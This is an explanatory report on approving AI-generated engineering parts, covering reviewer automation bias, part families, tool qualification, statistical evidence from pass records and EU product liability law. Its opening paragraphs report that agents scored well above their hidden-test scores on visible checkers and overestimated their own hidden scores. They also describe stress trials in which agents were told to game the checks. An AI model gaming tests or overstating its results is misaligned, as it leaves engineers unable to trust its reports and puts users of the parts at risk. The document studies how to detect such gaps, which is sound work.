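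OWE-Bench gives some idea of how much a visible checker can overstate a design's quality. Cole and colleagues could score 21 of its tasks on both provided and hidden cases, and agents averaged 18 points more on the provided ones. The gap was 35 points for Gemini 4 Argon and between 10 and 22 points for ten other models. Some of the gap may be due to the hidden cases being harder. The agents also overestimated their own hidden scores, so a company can't rely on an agent to warn it about the gap.

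Cole and colleagues looked for weaknesses in their checks before using them. They told agents to score as high as they could without doing the intended engineering. In some trials, they also gave the agents the checking program's source code. A company could attack its own checking software in the same way.

It could also measure how much the software misses, but auditing a sample of passed designs is an inefficient way to do it. Engineers who examine a random 100 of the 860 passed brackets have a 54% chance of finding none of the five defective ones. Planting known faults is faster. If the software catches all 59 planted faults, this supports a catch rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The result applies only to the kinds of fault planted, so it is best to get the faults from someone who didn't build the software and to add new ones as the generator changes.

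### What human reviewers miss

People find rare faults hard to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

In the bracket example, 68% of the flagged designs are defective, compared with 0.6% of the passed ones. Reviewing all 860 passed designs at two hours each would take 1,720 hours. If the reviewers missed 30% of the faults, they would find three or four of the five, spending nearly 500 hours per fault found.

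People also tend to accept automated recommendations without checking them properly, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some volunteers had a usually reliable automated aid that failed to report certain events, and they responded correctly to only 59% of those events. Volunteers without an aid responded correctly to 97% of them.

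Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but even experienced reviewers miss many of them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

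These percentages can't predict how many faulty brackets an engineer would approve, because a radiologist judges an image in minutes, while an engineer can take days, run a separate calculation and order a load test. But the engineers in the GKN study noticed themselves reading an AI reviewer's conclusion before its reasoning, which is the same kind of mistake.

Data on engineers reviewing generated parts are much harder to find than data on the generators. Zou and colleagues, for example, recorded how long GPT-6 Astra worked on its CAD models but not how long the reviewers worked. In a useful experiment, engineers would review generated brackets with planted faults, and half of the engineers would see an AI verdict. Researchers would measure how long each review took and note which faults each engineer missed.

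One of Zou and colleagues' tests shows how an AI reviewer could mislead a human one. Without a list of possible answers or web search, GPT-6 Astra identified a quick-disconnect coupling as a check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction. It correctly identified the spring, valve stem and disc, but mistook the function of the valve inside for that of the whole coupling. An engineer who read that convincing description first might test the part for the wrong function.

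It is therefore sensible to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures what they miss. A company could likewise add faulty designs to its review queue, as long as it removes them before manufacture.

Training enough reviewers is another problem. EASA notes that industry used to introduce new technologies slowly enough for staff to learn about them on the job, and that faster change has made it harder to build a knowledgeable workforce as quickly as companies want. EASA is writing about 3D printing, but companies can't quickly hire experienced stress engineers to review AI designs either.

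### Approving a family of parts

The main proposal for reducing this work is to check a whole range of designs once. Engineers already rely on this idea for the M5 bolts that hold the bracket. They don't run a new strength analysis for every bolt, because a standard fixes the shape and strength class, and the manufacturer tests samples.

A part family is a group of parts similar enough that tests on some of them support the others. EASA's supplement on printed parts describes how this might work. A company first completes at least one certification project, which shows that the design values from its test bars apply to a real part. It can then reuse those values for similar parts of similar criticality, with a summary of its development tests as support.

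There is no standard definition of "similar" yet. EASA expects to agree each case separately and to move towards more critical parts step by step. It also wants companies to state what each design value depends on, such as wall thickness, surface finish, and the part's position and orientation in the printer. Limits on these factors would be a natural way to define a family. If the tests covered walls from 2 to 6 mm thick, a generated strut 1 mm thick would be outside the family, even if it were made with the same printer and powder.

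A fixed parametric template is stricter. An engineer designs the shape once, and the software can change only a few dimensions within set limits. The FDA's design envelopes for patient-matched implants use the same principle.

Suppose a template for the plain bracket allows an arm length L (the distance from the bolts to the load) of 60 to 80 mm, a width b of 60 to 80 mm and a thickness t of 8 to 12 mm. With a force F of 500 N, the earlier hand formula gives a bending stress of:

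6FL/(bt²)

The stress is highest with the longest arm, the smallest width and the smallest thickness. That combination gives 62.5 MPa, so one calculation covers the bending stress of every bracket the template can produce.

Some calculations are harder. Stress around a notch might peak in the middle of the range, so engineers would simulate the extreme combinations and a selection of others. A design with three adjustable dimensions has 8 extreme combinations, but one with 20 has more than a million. A topology optimiser may control the densities of many thousands of elements, so no practical set of simulations could cover everything it might produce. The proposal's main weakness is that it works best for the simple designs that benefit least from a generator.

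### Approving the tool

Another option is to approve the generator and then trust its designs. The closest precedent in aviation is DO-330, a 2011 standard for qualifying the tools that developers use to write and test airborne software. Developers must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

The strictness depends on how critical the software is and what a faulty tool could do. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. For the most critical airborne software, they apply like this:

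| What an error in the tool could do | Level | Comparable tool for a bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the product | TQL-1 | A generator that sends designs straight to the printer |
| Miss a fault, when the developer also uses the tool's result to skip other work | TQL-4 | A stress checker whose approval also replaces a load test |
| Miss a fault, without replacing any other work | TQL-5 | A program that only automates measuring the holes |

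DO-330 doesn't govern brackets, so the last column is only a comparison.

At TQL-1, developers have to write detailed requirements for the tool, trace its code back to them and test it about as thoroughly as the airborne software itself. This is possible for a conventional program but very difficult for a language model, because developers can't identify the part of the network that implements a rule such as "leave 5 mm of metal beside each hole".

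Qualifying the checker is more practical. A short program that measures the metal beside each hole has a clear requirement and gives the same result each time for the same file. An unqualified language model can then propose any number of shapes. GKN's agent worked similarly, using the company's verified tools for the calculations. But qualification shows only that the checker meets its requirements, so a load case could still be missing.

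### What 3,000 passes can prove

Could a generator earn approval through a long record of good designs? Suppose it produces n designs, each with the same independent probability p of failing. As with the samples for design values, setting the chance of a perfect record to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with it, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

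The rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, after 3,000 passes without a failure. A generator with exactly that failure rate would still have a 5% chance of producing 3,000 good designs in a row. To support a limit of 1 in a million, the company would need 3 million passes with no failures. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

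Getting even 3,000 passes would take 36,000 hours, or about 20 years for one engineer, if each design takes 12 hours to check, as in the example at the start. A quick automated check would take far less time, but a "pass" would mean only that the software found no problems.

The designs also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 brackets are 30 basic layouts in 100 sizes each. If all sizes of a layout tend to pass or fail together, the record is closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

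A model update voids the calculation because the formula assumes that p stays the same. Even a small version change can alter performance substantially: Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 29.1% on OWE-Bench, and Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6%. A model with a higher average may still fail at tasks the old one could do. If the vendor changes the model, its instructions or the CAD library it uses, the count has to start again unless the company can show that the change doesn't affect its designs. With updates every six months, completing 3,000 checks before the next update would take 40 engineers working full-time.

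A new kind of part has the same effect. Passing 3,000 plate brackets is very weak evidence about a hinge, because a hinge has to move and can jam or wear out.

### Is approving designs in bulk a good idea?

The best argument for checking a shared template is that engineers can study one template much more carefully than a thousand separate parts. The drawback is that any fault they miss will appear in every part made from it.

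Suppose a review has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If engineers separately review 1,000 designs that each start with such a fault, about 10 will get through. If they instead review one faulty template used for all 1,000 parts, there is a 1% chance that they miss the fault and every part is dangerous. The average number of dangerous parts is 10 in both cases, but a missed fault in the template could ground a whole fleet of aircraft at once.

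But the company could spend 100 times as long on the template and still use only a tenth of the reviewing hours. If this cut the chance of missing the fault to 0.1%, the average number of dangerous parts would fall from 10 to 1. The company would also know which parts to recall if it discovered the fault later.

EASA thinks regulators are unlikely at first to accept a part in the most critical class if it relies on several load paths for safety and all of them are printed. This caution makes sense because the same hidden printing fault could weaken both the main path and the backup.

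Approving a fixed template is therefore reasonable if software enforces its limits and engineers still inspect samples of the manufactured parts. The case for approving a free-form generator is much weaker, because nobody can list everything it might design and an update can change its behaviour before the company has collected enough evidence. For now, it is better to let such a generator propose shapes and keep the checks separate.

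### Who signs for the design?

AI can't hold a design approval or an engineering licence, so a company or a person must take responsibility. In aviation, that responsibility falls mainly on the design approval holder. EASA expects the holder to ensure that its own staff, the factory and any subcontractors know enough about the technology and understand their roles. For a medical device, the manufacturer is responsible even if another company supplied the design software.

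In the United States, a licensed professional engineer usually has to seal the designs of buildings, bridges and other public works. State laws require the engineer to be in "responsible charge", which broadly means directly controlling and personally supervising the work. Many states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so a bracket inside a drug pump may not need a licensed engineer's seal.

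In 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy stating that AI can't be accountable for engineering work or replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement.

In case 24-02 of the National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board, an engineer used an AI drafting tool to produce design documents and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found that some dimensions didn't line up and safety features were missing. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, but it didn't object to the tool itself.

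At 12 hours per design and 1,800 working hours a year, one engineer can properly check 150 designs a year. An engineer who seals 40 a day has 12 minutes for each, which isn't enough to repeat even one serious stress analysis. Faster software can reduce the 12 hours, but the engineer has to know what it checked and what it left out.

### Product liability in the European Union

If a generated bracket breaks and injures someone in the EU, the injured person may be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules for such claims for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 to 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

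The directive counts software and digital manufacturing files as products. It defines the latter as digital versions or templates that contain the information needed to make an object by automatically controlling machinery. Machine code for milling the bracket fits this definition. One of the directive's introductory recitals gives the example of a defective CAD file for a 3D-printed product that causes harm.

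The rules cover commercial supply, even without payment. A company that gives away a bracket file to attract customers may therefore be placing it on the market, while a hobbyist who shares the same file for free outside any business is not.

Several companies could be liable for the same broken bracket:

- The company that makes the bracket, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under its own name counts as its manufacturer. Using an AI design service doesn't change this.
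- If another company builds the bracket into a larger product, such as a child's car seat, the makers of both the seat and the bracket can be liable. The bracket's maker can escape liability by proving that the fault came from the seat's design or from the seat maker's instructions.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer can be liable too.
- A company that substantially modifies a product after its original sale, outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it again counts as a manufacturer. Cutting metal out of a finished bracket to save weight could qualify if it creates a new danger that the original maker hadn't foreseen.

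The liability of the AI design tool's vendor is less clear. Its software is a product, so an injured person could argue that a defect in the software caused the weak bracket. But the vendor could reply that the software was only meant to suggest shapes for an engineer to check. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules, and the bracket's manufacturer will usually be easier to sue.

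### What the injured person has to prove

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, so meeting the specification isn't a complete defence. For example, if people can be expected to stand on a bracket, the manufacturer can't avoid liability just by showing that nobody gave the optimiser that load case.

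The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

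A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the injured person faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, they need only show that it is likely. The manufacturer can still try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company should therefore keep the geometry file, the generator's version and settings, the load cases, the test results and the reviewers' decisions. The right to compensation normally expires after 10 years, so the company should keep these records for at least that long.

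A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might cover a new kind of failure in a printed lattice, but it wouldn't cover a strut buckling if an ordinary analysis would have predicted it, however unusual the shape.

Compensation covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work. If the bracket falls from a factory wall, an injured worker can claim under these rules, but the factory would have to claim for its damaged machine under its contract or other laws.

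Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person under the directive. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover some of it from the other. A bracket maker should therefore check what its contract with the AI vendor allows it to recover.

### Which countries have changed their laws?

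EU countries have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many started late. Reed Smith found in a summer 2026 survey that three of the 27 (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia) had finished. Another 12 had draft laws, and seven had taken only early steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since finished too. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. At least four countries have therefore completed the process, and others may have done so since the summer.

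The delay matters because the directive doesn't apply directly within each country. Until a country changes its law, an injured person there may have to rely on the older rules, which were written before most software existed and don't mention digital manufacturing files.

The new laws will also differ between countries. Finland plans to keep its rule that manufacturers are liable even for defects nobody could have discovered, while Germany generally keeps the defence that a defect could not have been discovered. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make the presumption easier to use in technically complex cases, though it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

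*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) describes how member states' rules on evidence differ. Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to create new documents by compiling or organising information it already has. Finland would limit orders to how a company presents existing evidence. A Danish court could therefore order a manufacturer to assemble a readable history of a generated bracket from scattered logs and test files, while a Finnish court might not be able to.
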